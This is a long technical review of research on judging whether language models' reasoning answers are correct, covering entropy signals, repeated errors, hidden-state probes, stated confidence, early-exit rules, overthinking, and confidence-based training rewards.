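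*InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the token entropy of five models, with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters, at each step as they read solutions written by other models. The solutions came from ProcessBench, in which people have marked the first wrong step. On average, correct solutions ended with lower entropy than incorrect ones for all five models and on all four sets of problems. Entropy declined less for the two Qwen3 models on two of the sets. This fits the finding of Kim and colleagues, described earlier, that token entropy fell in much the same way in right and wrong solutions for two other Qwen models.

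A real average difference between groups of traces can still be of little use for judging a single step. When Wei and colleagues used the fall in entropy at each step to tell correct steps from first errors, the AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.53, which is about chance.

These results are compatible with Zhao's because answer entropy and token entropy behave differently near the end of a trace. By then, the model has usually written its answer or everything needed to state it, so nearly all sampled completions give the same answer, and answer entropy is low whether that answer is right or wrong. Token entropy can still be high if the text contains false starts, changes of method or other passages where the next word is hard to predict. Such passages may be more common when the reasoning has gone wrong.

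The groups also count falls in entropy differently. Suppose entropy goes from 1.0 to 0.2, up to 0.8 and down to 0.1. Zhao's total is the start minus the end, or 0.9, and the rise in the middle makes the trace fail the monotonicity test. Jiang and colleagues add up the falls and ignore the rises, which gives 1.5 before their adjustment for length and a small allowance for noise. The rise allows a higher score here because entropy can then fall again. They use this score as a training reward only for responses with the right answer, because they do not regard a fall in entropy as proof that a step is correct.

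Uncertainty measured on the tokens of the final answer is especially unreliable. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, the AUROC of answer-token entropy ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 for the same model, depending on the test. According to Michael and colleagues, a likely cause is that once the reasoning contains a phrase such as "the answer should be C", the model gives C a high probability simply because it has already named it.

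Entropy across the answers from eight independent attempts was far steadier, with average AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.88 for the eight models tested. Each attempt starts from the question alone, so a mistake in one does not carry over to the others.

### Errors that repeat

Repeated attempts reveal a mistake only if the model does not make it every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors this method misses. They recorded the answer a model gives when the software always picks the most likely token, then sampled 15 more answers with some randomness. If the original answer was wrong and all 15 others meant the same thing as the original, they called it a self-consistent error.

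Tan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion on short factual questions from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA (general knowledge), so the results do not directly cover long reasoning. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but they made about as many self-consistent errors, in which the same wrong answer recurs, as smaller models did, or slightly more. Resampling therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

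The researchers then measured how well several signals separate right answers from each type of error. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ:

| Signal | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Entropy across sampled answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal states | 0.91 | 0.73 |

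Entropy across samples does worse than chance at distinguishing self-consistent errors from right answers, almost by definition, because these errors have the lowest possible entropy and the samples for a right answer sometimes disagree. The other signals do not depend on disagreement, but they also lose accuracy on these errors, so self-consistent errors resemble right answers in other ways too.

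A different model often does not make the same mistake. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

Step-by-step reasoning makes repeated errors more likely. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compared Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with their reasoning mode switched on and off, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Each model answered 1,171 problems from five tests eight times in each mode. For every problem with at least two wrong answers, the study calculated the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random are the same:

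C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) ÷ n(n − 1)

Here n is the number of wrong answers, nₐ is the number of times the wrong answer a appears, and the sum is over each distinct wrong answer. If a model gives five wrong answers to the tablet problem, four of them "Thursday at 4 p.m." and one "midnight on Wednesday", C is (4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 4) = 0.6.

On MATH-500, reasoning raised this probability from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8B model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32B model. It rose in all ten combinations of model and test, with a median increase of 0.13. A model gets fewer problems wrong when it reasons, and those may be unusual problems, so a second comparison used only problems that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning. The probability rose in all nine combinations that had enough such problems.

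Agreement between attempts still helps flag wrong answers despite this concentration of errors. For the 8B model, its AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95 without. On the other four tests combined, it was 0.81 with reasoning and 0.87 without. The 32B model showed a similarly small drop with reasoning on. On two of the five individual tests, agreement predicted correctness no better with reasoning off than with it on.

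The practical harm is also smaller than the concentration of errors suggests, because reasoning prevents many errors. With reasoning on, the models got fewer than half of their attempts right on 14% of problems, compared with 37% with reasoning off. A majority vote is most likely to fail on these problems. Giving more weight to votes with higher confidence did not beat a simple majority vote by a statistically significant margin in any of 280 combinations of method, model and test.

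Multiple-choice tests understate how well agreement predicts correctness, because a model that guesses will sometimes be right by luck, and no signal from the model can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, agreement between Gemma-3-12B's attempts had an AUROC of 0.61. The model was right 39% of the time. At that accuracy, by the study's calculation, no signal could have exceeded 0.74 if the model guessed whenever it did not know the answer.

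A model's repeated answers to a hard question can mostly agree and still often be wrong. The study cites Ding (2026), in which GPT-4.1, a commercial model, was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its attempts at a GPQA-Diamond question agreed. The figure is approximate because members of a graduate course submitted the runs without logging the exact model version.

### What a model's internal states reveal

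A language model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is right. They need answers marked right or wrong to train the probe, but it can then score new answers without an answer key or repeated attempts.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on six open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. These models often reach an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and try again. The researchers split the reasoning traces at these words, and Gemini 2.0 Flash picked out the answer in each part and compared it with the correct one. The probes learned to use the model's hidden state at the end of each part to predict whether Gemini had marked the answer correct.

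The next table shows how well probes trained on one test worked on others, for an 8B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions. Each cell gives the AUROC followed by the expected calibration error.

| Training questions | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2025 | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
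| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH. On the harder AIME problems, they still ranked answers fairly well, but their probabilities were off by 25 to 31 percentage points on average. A user who accepted every answer with a probe score above 90% would therefore need a new threshold for such problems. The AIME figures are rough because that test has only 30 problems.

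Probes transferred better from logic to mathematics than from mathematics to logic. A probe trained on GSM8K was little better than chance on KnowLogic, while a probe trained on KnowLogic ranked mathematical answers better than logical ones. Logical answers may be harder to judge from this model's hidden states, since even the KnowLogic probe reached only 0.67 on them.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* found a similar loss of calibration when moving between models. It combined six signals, including a probe and agreement, into a single score. When fitted on Gemma-3 models, the score still ranked Olmo-3 answers well, but its calibration error was 0.34, compared with 0.10 when fitted on Olmo-3 itself.

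The probe results show that hidden states contain information related to correctness, but not that the model fully uses it. Zhang and colleagues found that models often continued reasoning after the probe had given their current answer a high score. The information is also incomplete. In Tan and colleagues' table, the probe of internal states, trained on TriviaQA, was the best of the four signals on self-consistent errors but did much worse on them than on errors that vary.

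### Stated confidence

Asking a model how sure it is requires neither extra attempts nor access to its internal states. In Michael and colleagues' study, models' stated confidence exceeded their accuracy by an average of nine percentage points. The newest models they tested included Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, so the gap may be a different size in the frontier models of late 2026.

The nine-point gap is an average over easy and hard tests. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the models were right 58.6% of the time and tended to be overconfident. On science questions and reading comprehension, where they did well, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists have long observed this "hard-easy effect" in people. It arises when confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder, so a model's average overconfidence depends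 on the mix of questions.

Michael and colleagues created a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the subject. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has reached. It guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within a given number of years of the truth. The researchers calculated the actual probability from US life tables. For a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34%, but the actual probability was 10%. For a margin of 20 years, it averaged 81%, and the actual probability was 92%.

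The five reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the six chat models. Their average calibration error was 0.04, compared with 0.15, and the correlation between stated and actual probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48. They may not do as well when the error is in their own reasoning. The uncertainty in LifeEval comes from how long people live, which a model can estimate from general knowledge. A model that has miscounted the gaps between tablets would have to detect its own error before it could lower its confidence.

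Doubt expressed in words can also be less informative than it appears. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* counted expressions such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's responses to MATH-500. Responses with fewer of them were more likely to be right, with an AUROC of 0.81. But longer responses contain more of these words, and wrong responses tended to be longer. With the effect of length removed, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

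## How a model decides it has reasoned enough, and when it stops on a wrong answer

Software can use confidence and agreement to decide when to cut a model's reasoning short. If nothing interferes, the reasoning ends when the model writes its closing token, which it does without any check of the answer.

Models often keep reasoning long after their answer has settled. *Concise-9B* (2026) tested this by forcing an answer after every 2,048 tokens of reasoning. It counts an answer as fixed once every forced answer from then on matches the final one. On two sets of problems, the answer became fixed before the end in 88% and 83% of traces, and in half of all traces this happened within the first 36% of the reasoning. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) located the step where the right answer first appears. In more than half the samples from every model, many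 steps added nothing useful, and Qwen3-8B did little better than a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Training can change where a model stops reasoning. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) used completed traces to find where the answer had become stable. It then trained the model to predict the token that ends its reasoning at those points, while keeping its other predictions close to the original. After this training, Qwen3-4B used 40% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and lost half a percentage point of accuracy.

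A stable answer may still be wrong. *ESTAR* (2026) defines a stopping point as safe if the model, when made to answer there, gives the same answer as it does after its full trace. By this definition, a model that would still give the wrong answer "Thursday at 4 p.m." after its full trace can safely stop as soon as it has multiplied ten tablets by eight hours.

### Early-exit rules

An early-exit rule is a procedure that ends the reasoning before the model does. It interrupts the trace at intervals, forces a trial answer and decides from that answer whether to stop. Some rules, such as DEER, stop when the trial answer's confidence passes a threshold. They usually calculate confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

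C = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90, its confidence C is about 0.956, just above a threshold of 0.95. Other rules, such as Answer Convergence, don't use confidence and instead stop the reasoning when consecutive trial answers match.

Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, argue that these rules detect only readiness, meaning that the model can already produce a confident or repeated answer. Convergence is a different condition, in which the reasoning has stopped adding anything new. Their own rule, PUMA, looks for convergence first and tests the answer afterwards:

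1. **Divide the trace into steps.** PUMA splits the text at blank lines and merges short paragraphs, aiming for steps of 200 to 1,000 characters.
2. **Flag redundant steps.** A small language model turns each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If a step is similar enough to the one before it, PUMA flags it as a possible place to stop.
3. **Probe the answer.** At a flagged step, PUMA forces a trial answer and calculates its confidence. It then lets the model continue to the next flagged step and forces another.
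4. **Stop or continue.** PUMA ends the reasoning if the first answer's confidence is above 0.98, the second answer is the same, and confidence has not fallen by more than 0.03. Otherwise the model carries on.

PUMA has a fallback for traces that repeat themselves. After 50 steps, it stops if several steps in a row are redundant and at least one earlier trial answer had a confidence above 0.8.

The small model in step 2 had to learn that a later step can make progress even if it shares a topic with an earlier one. Min and colleagues trained it on pairs of steps that GPT-5-mini labelled as new or redundant, and on redundant steps that another model wrote for the training. At the chosen threshold, it classified about 92% of held-out pairs correctly.

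None of the four steps uses the correct answer, so if a model miscounts the tablets, restates "80 hours, so Thursday at 4 p.m." twice and stays confident, PUMA will stop it there.

### Ready but not finished

Min and colleagues tested five open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and science problems. Between 41% and 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model's trial answer first matched its final answer. This figure somewhat overstates the waste, because a model can reach its eventual answer, abandon it and come back. *Concise-9B* avoids this problem by requiring every later check to give the same answer.

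So much apparent waste makes it tempting to stop as soon as an answer repeats. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the strongest of the five models, the results averaged over five tests were:

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| None (full reasoning) | 81.7% | – |
| Repeated answer (Answer Convergence) | 23.2% | 90.9% |
| Confidence threshold (DEER) | 81.3% | 22.4% |
| PUMA | 82.5% | 28.2% |

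With the repeated-answer rule, the model solved none of the problems from AIME 2024 or AIME 2025. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) found that the rule reduced Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 78.4% to 51.1% on a different mix of tests.

PUMA's small advantage over full reasoning is less certain. It depends on AIME 2024, where the gain was equivalent to two of the 30 problems. Of the other four tests, PUMA did better on one and worse on three. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that PUMA saved over a quarter of the tokens with little or no loss of accuracy.

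To see why simple rules fail, Min and colleagues found the first step in each complete trace at which each signal would have stopped the model. The confidence signal would stop it when the score rose above 0.95, and the repetition signal would stop it after three identical trial answers in a row. The table shows how often the answer at that step was wrong, averaged over the five models.

| Test | Confidence signal | Repetition signal |
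|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 27.9% | 37.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 38.2% | 64.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 42.4% | 76.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 68.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 60.6% | 74.6% |
| Average | 44.4% | 64.1% |

If the model had continued, it would have corrected 42.4% of the wrong answers that triggered the confidence signal and 54.8% of those that triggered the repetition signal. The others were still wrong at the end of the full trace, so stopping early on them would have saved tokens without lowering accuracy.

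A model can repeat a wrong answer several times in a row while it is still working on the problem, because forcing an answer makes it give whatever its unfinished work suggests. On two of the harder tests, Min and colleagues tried five confidence thresholds and required one to eight identical answers in a row before stopping, but no setting both avoided most wrong stops and saved many tokens.

These rates seem at odds with DEER's results, however. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, they imply that roughly a fifth of confidence-based stops would replace a right final answer with a wrong one, yet DEER lowered that model's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Min and colleagues looked for a confident answer after every step, while DEER normally checks only at turning points marked by words such as "Wait". This probably explains the difference, because each extra check is another chance to stop while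 the model is confident in a wrong answer.

An experiment on PUMA also supports this. Removing the redundancy test made PUMA probe for an answer after every step, which resulted in 3.3 times as many probes. The accuracy of a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 60.2% to 56.1%. Removing the confidence requirement instead lowered accuracy to 53.7%, so PUMA relies on readiness as well as convergence.

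Reasoning can also converge without reaching a correct answer. When PUMA's fallback stopped a trace, the answer was wrong both with and without the early stop in 53% to 68% of cases, depending on the model. These traces had stopped making progress without reaching a solution.

### How confidence changes during a trace

Hosseini and colleagues looked for signs of failure in how a model's confidence changes as it reasons. On AIME problems, Qwen3-4B's traces averaged about 12,000 tokens when the answer was right and more than 25,000 when it was wrong. Confidence tended to rise quickly and stay high in correct traces, while it fluctuated in wrong ones. But it eventually rose in wrong traces too, so confidence was a better predictor of correctness in the early steps than in the late ones.

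Their rule, CoDE-Stop, therefore has two ways to end a trace. It stops when confidence passes a threshold, which rises from 0.90 to 0.95 over the first two steps. It also stops when signs of trouble accumulate. A step counts as unstable if

2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ < 0.55

where cᵢ is the confidence at that step and cᵢ₋₁ the confidence at the step before. The left side is what confidence would be at the next step if it kept changing at the same rate. A fall from 0.80 to 0.65 gives 0.50, which counts as unstable, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.65 gives 0.80, which does not.

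The rule adds up the unstable steps and gives early ones more weight. In a 10,000-token trace, an unstable step at token 1,000 counts 3.3 times as much as one at the end. Once the total reaches a set limit, the rule stops the reasoning and makes the model answer.

Across four tests, CoDE-Stop reduced Qwen3-4B's average reasoning from 8,344 to 5,865 tokens and its accuracy from 78.4% to 76.9%. It stops the reasoning either when confidence is high or when there is evidence that the reasoning is failing. Both kinds of stop produce an ordinary-looking final answer, so the user cannot tell which one occurred unless the software records why it stopped.

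### Reasoning past the right answer

Longer reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, forced an answer before the first line of each trace and again after every line, then compared these answers with the answer key. They call it harmful overthinking when a model has the right answer at some point but ends with a wrong one. This is how often it happened in two open-weight language models:

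| Model | GPQA | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22.1% | 33.3% |
| InternS1 | 20.3% | 33.3% |

If every trace had stopped at its first right answer, Qwen3 would have scored 77.9% on GPQA instead of 55.8%, and 91.7% on AIME 2025 instead of 58.3%. No usable rule can achieve this, because it requires knowing the right answer.

The GPQA rates probably include some lucky guesses. Qwen3's traces on that test averaged about 126 lines, and a model that switches between four options over so many forced answers may well name the right one by chance. Caldarella and colleagues doubt that chance explains the effect, because in their tests of models that work with images as well as text, harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%). Luck is also unlikely to explain it on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, although that test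 is small.

To find out what goes wrong, the researchers had another model, Qwen3.6-35B, compare the last point at which the answer was right with the end of the trace. They did this for 4,842 traces, all from models that work with images, and sorted the errors into three types:

- **Visual errors.** One model correctly counted six bricks, then claimed that two were missing on the right and changed its answer to five.
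- **Logical errors.** A model correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared from a food web. It then switched to herring, although its own explanation stated that herring would increase.
- **Calculation errors.** A model with the right angle, 65°, went on to derive 2x = 23° and concluded that x = 61°.

Calculation errors were not the most common type for any model on any test. Visual errors reached 73.8% for one model on MathVision, and logical errors reached 70.9% for another on MathVerse. There is no matching breakdown for the text-only models, so their balance of logical and calculation errors is unknown.

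Stopping at a repeated answer did not prevent harmful overthinking. When the researchers ended each trace after five steps with the same answer, average accuracy on the image tests fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and the reported rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. When they ended it after two such steps, accuracy was 63.2% and the rate was 14.1%. The rate can rise if a model moves from a right answer to a wrong one and the rule stops it before it can return.

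The size of the rise in harmful overthinking is doubtful, though. The full-length figures imply that the traces never reached a right answer for 23.4% of questions. Shortening the same traces cannot reduce that share, yet the figures for the five-step rule imply that it was only 17.3%. The fall in accuracy is therefore firmer evidence against the rule than the rise in harmful overthinking.

### Wrong answers and unfinished ones

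Most tests give a response that runs out of room the same zero as a wrong answer. But an unfinished response does not look complete, so it is much less likely to mislead anyone. Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, separate these outcomes with a method from medical statistics called competing risks. Medical researchers use it when a patient could experience any of several events and the study may end before any of them happens. Here the events are finishing with a right answer and finishing with a wrong one, and the study ends when the response reaches its token limit. At any limit B, three probabilities add up to one:

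P(right by B) + P(wrong by B) + P(unfinished at B) = 1

One of their examples asks for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. In one attempt, Qwen3-8B found it after 1,478 tokens. In another, it calculated the remainder of 6,241 divided by 97 as 13 instead of 33, rejected 97 and answered 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third attempt was still testing the number 43 when it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens.

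The researchers ran ten open-weight models on 1,387 problems from MATH, ten times each. The table's last column, calculated from their counts, gives accuracy for finished responses only.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unfinished | Right among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.2% | 25.1% | 0.7% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.2% | 12.8% | 2.0% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 97.7% |
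| Gemma 4 31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 97.6% |

Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B differed by only three points in overall accuracy, but Qwen3 8B gave six times as many wrong answers. Most of Qwen3.5 9B's failures were unfinished responses. When it did finish on these problems, its answer was as likely to be correct as one from the much larger Gemma model. That might not hold with a higher limit, since some of the unfinished responses would then end in wrong answers. The models ran with their extended reasoning mode off, so the figures describe fairly short solutions.

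When a response finishes also helps predict whether its answer is right. For all ten models, the rate at which unfinished responses reached a right answer rose early and then declined. For the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models and Gemma 4 31B, the rate of wrong answers eventually overtook it, and responses that finished after that point were more likely to be wrong than right.

Forcing a model to answer makes it hard to tell whether it reached a wrong conclusion or had not finished reasoning. In Hosseini and colleagues' comparison, even the runs without early stopping had to produce an answer at the limit of about 32,000 tokens, so the long traces with wrong answers probably include many in which the model had not settled on an answer.

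### Written doubt

Cutting a trace short also removes any doubts the model would have written later. Kim and colleagues argue that such doubts are an important part of successful reasoning. They use the term epistemic verbalization for text in which a model assesses its own progress, such as "Is that step correct?" They argue that an internal assessment has little effect on later reasoning until the model writes it down, because each new token depends on the text before it.

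The probe results described earlier suggest that, in the tablet problem, the model's internal states might contain some indication that 80 hours is wrong. If the model writes "Wait, how many gaps are there between ten tablets?", it will probably count the gaps next; otherwise, it will probably convert 80 hours into days. Like the partial products in a long multiplication, the written question puts something the model has already computed into a form that later steps can use, though it adds no new facts about the tablets.

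Kim and colleagues also prove that occasional doubts can be enough. Suppose that, whenever uncertainty is above a low level ε, the model has at least a probability p of writing a doubt that reduces uncertainty by at least δ. If uncertainty starts at H₀, the expected number of steps to reach ε is at most

(H₀ − ε) ÷ (p · δ)

With H₀ = 1.39 nats, ε = 0.07, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the limit is 66 steps. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the doubts are informative. If the uncertainty is the model's own answer entropy, the result guarantees only that the model will become certain, possibly of a wrong answer.

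To test the idea, the researchers prevented two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models from writing words associated with doubt, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe". Performance dropped by 25% for the 32B model and 19% for the 14B model. Both still performed fairly well, and their traces suggest they expressed doubt in other ways. The experiment may therefore understate the value of doubt, though blocking common words could also harm a model's reasoning in ways unrelated to doubt.

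Adding doubt was harder. Inserting "Wait" just before Qwen3-14B-Base's final answer did not help, because the reasoning was largely over by then. Showing the model two example solutions full of self-questioning before it began helped substantially.

In a further experiment, training Qwen3-14B-Base on 800 traces that contained "Wait" an average of 77 times each raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.7% to 60.0%. Models then rewrote the solutions without the doubts, using the original traces as a guide. Trained on these versions, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 13.3% when a stronger model had rewritten them and 3.3% when it had rewritten them itself. Rewriting probably also removed false starts and corrections, so the lower scores may not be due to missing doubt alone.

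Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed the opposite pattern, falling from 16.7% to zero after training on the doubt-filled traces but reaching 20.0% with the stronger model's rewritten ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model having almost never produced words like "Wait" before, so that it could not easily learn to use them.

The researchers caution that even where written doubt helps control the reasoning, it does not guarantee a correct answer. They also warn that long, self-questioning traces may lead people to trust a model's answers too much.

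## How training widens or narrows the gap

An early-exit rule reads a model's confidence but leaves the model unchanged. Training can change the confidence itself. In reinforcement learning, which produces most reasoning models, the model makes several attempts at a question and a program gives each attempt a score, the reward. Training then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A widely used version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

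advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model solves the tablet problem in two of eight attempts, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Each right attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Confidence doesn't affect these figures, so a wrong answer given with 50% confidence gets the same penalty as one given with 99%.

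### Committing to an answer too early

A model can settle on an answer before it has written the reasoning meant to produce it. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, call this premature confidence. To measure it, they cut each reasoning trace at eleven checkpoints, from 0% to 100% of its length, and make the model answer several times at each one. The confidence trajectory is the share of answers at each checkpoint that match the model's final answer.

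The researchers then calculate Spearman's rank correlation between these numbers and the order of the checkpoints. The correlation is 1 if agreement rises at every checkpoint and near 0 if there is no trend. They classify a trace as prematurely confident if its correlation is below 0.4 and as progressively confident otherwise. Because the correlation uses only the order of the numbers, a trace whose agreement rises gradually from 90% to 100% counts as progressively confident. But a second measure, which uses the numbers themselves, gave the same classification for more than 87% of traces.

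Gai and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a 32B Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A third model, o3-mini, split each reasoning trace into single statements and checked each one against the question and the statements before it. The table shows the average number of flaws o3-mini found per trace.

| Questions | Premature | Progressive |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense (CSQA) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
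| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| Law-school admission (LSAT) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| Multi-step stories and puzzles (MuSR) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The LSAT questions are puzzles about ordering and grouping, not legal arguments. The difference between premature and progressive traces is large for commonsense questions but only about 10% for GPQA and MuSR. Among right answers to commonsense questions, 12.5% of premature traces contained a flaw, compared with 3.7% of progressive ones (using a cutoff of 0.5), so the difference does not arise simply because wrong answers have worse reasoning.

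The automatic checker is not entirely reliable, however. The flaw it reported most often was a final answer that contradicted the trace. In Gai and colleagues' example of this flaw, the question asks which idea James might not like. The model writes that James would probably favour the "control model" and answers "manual", so its answer is consistent with its trace. The overall pattern was the same with DeepSeek-R1 as the checker, but two language models can make the same mistake.

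Ordinary training for correct answers can encourage early commitment. Gai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 936 from 467, 55 and 524 (467 + 524 − 55). At some points in training, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only the equation. When the researchers told one such version to write out its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 problems, and its traces contained 169 flaws. A version that had kept reasoning solved 98, with two flaws in its traces.

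### Rewarding gradual confidence

To counter this, Gai and colleagues subtract a penalty from each attempt's advantage, a method they call progressive confidence shaping. They force answers at six evenly spaced checkpoints and calculate

penalty = η · (0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.1c₃ − 0.1c₄ − 0.3c₅ − 0.5c₆)

where η sets the strength and c₁ to c₆ are the shares of forced answers that match the right answer. The paper's abstract describes the method as needing no external labels, but this calculation requires an answer key.

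With η = 1, a trace in which the share rises evenly from 0 to 1 gains 0.70, and one in which it falls evenly from 1 to 0 loses 0.70. If the share stays constant, the weights cancel and the penalty is zero, whether the model is right from the start or sure of the wrong answer, "Thursday at 4 p.m.", throughout. The method therefore rewards progress towards the right answer, which is roughly what true-answer gain measures. Only the ordinary reward discourages a wrong answer that never changes.

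On hard Countdown problems, shaping raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 19.1% to 61.1% and reduced the share of traces with a flaw from 93.5% to 45.5%. Some of the accuracy gain came from partial credit for wrong attempts that passed through the right answer. When shaping applied only to right attempts, accuracy rose by 24 points instead of 42. On easier problems, it rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 43.3% of problems at least once in 64 attempts, up from 36.7%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

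Gai and colleagues attribute the larger gains on hard problems to a limit of ordinary training, which can only reinforce reasoning that the model sometimes produces. On hard problems, the model rarely works its way gradually to an answer, so it learns to commit to one early, even where careful reasoning would help.

Part of this pattern may come from how premature confidence is measured, though. The researchers score it on Countdown with the same weighted sum, in which a higher score means earlier commitment. A model that is wrong at every checkpoint scores zero, so it counts as more premature than one that gradually reaches the right answer, which scores below zero. After ordinary GRPO, the average score was −0.276 on easy problems and −0.018 on hard ones, where fewer than one attempt in five succeeded.

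Larger models also committed to an answer earlier. In Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the share of premature traces on chemistry questions rose with size, even among traces with right answers and before any reinforcement learning. A larger model may know more of the answers without working them out, so this need not be a defect.

### Rewarding certainty without an answer key

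Reinforcement learning usually needs an answer key or a program that can check answers. *Intuitor*, the method introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), uses the model's own certainty as the reward instead. It measures self-certainty at each token as

self-certainty = −(1 ÷ |V|) · Σ log(|V| · p(v))

where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, p(v) is the probability of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of four equally likely tokens, self-certainty is zero. If one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, it is about 2.08. The reward is the average over all the tokens in a response. A related method, entropy minimisation, rewards low average token entropy.

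Neither reward depends on whether the answer is right, so "Thursday at 4 p.m." can get the same reward as "Thursday at 8 a.m." Training on such a reward favours responses the model is more certain of, so it can still raise accuracy if those responses are right more often.

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how long this benefit lasts by training several models on 7,500 MATH problems with self-certainty as the reward. The table shows the models' accuracy on MATH-500 after different numbers of training steps.

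| Model | Start | 20 steps | 40 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 49.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 67.0% |

The early improvement in Qwen2.5-3B was mostly a matter of formatting. In the first 20 steps, the number of right answers in the required format rose from 260 to 288, but the number in any format went from 291 to 289. By step 40 it had fallen to 261. (The paper's text gives 235, but its own breakdown shows that this is the number of wrong answers.)

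Rewarding certainty can also help a model finish before it reaches its token limit. Zhang and colleagues show traces in which Qwen3-1.7B found the right answer, then kept checking it until it hit the limit. With low token entropy as the reward, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH-500, where responses were limited to 3,072 tokens. Its score fell from 50.0% to 30.8% on AIME 2025, where the limit was 20,480. The different limits may explain much of this contrast.

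Shorter reasoning can make a model overconfident. Words such as "but", "wait" and "perhaps" often come at points where the next token is hard to predict, so rewarding predictable text discourages them. They became more than a third less frequent in Qwen3-1.7B's responses within 80 steps of self-certainty training. Zhang and colleagues argue that this decline at first reduces excessive hesitation but later causes overconfidence, because the model stops exploring alternatives to its first idea.

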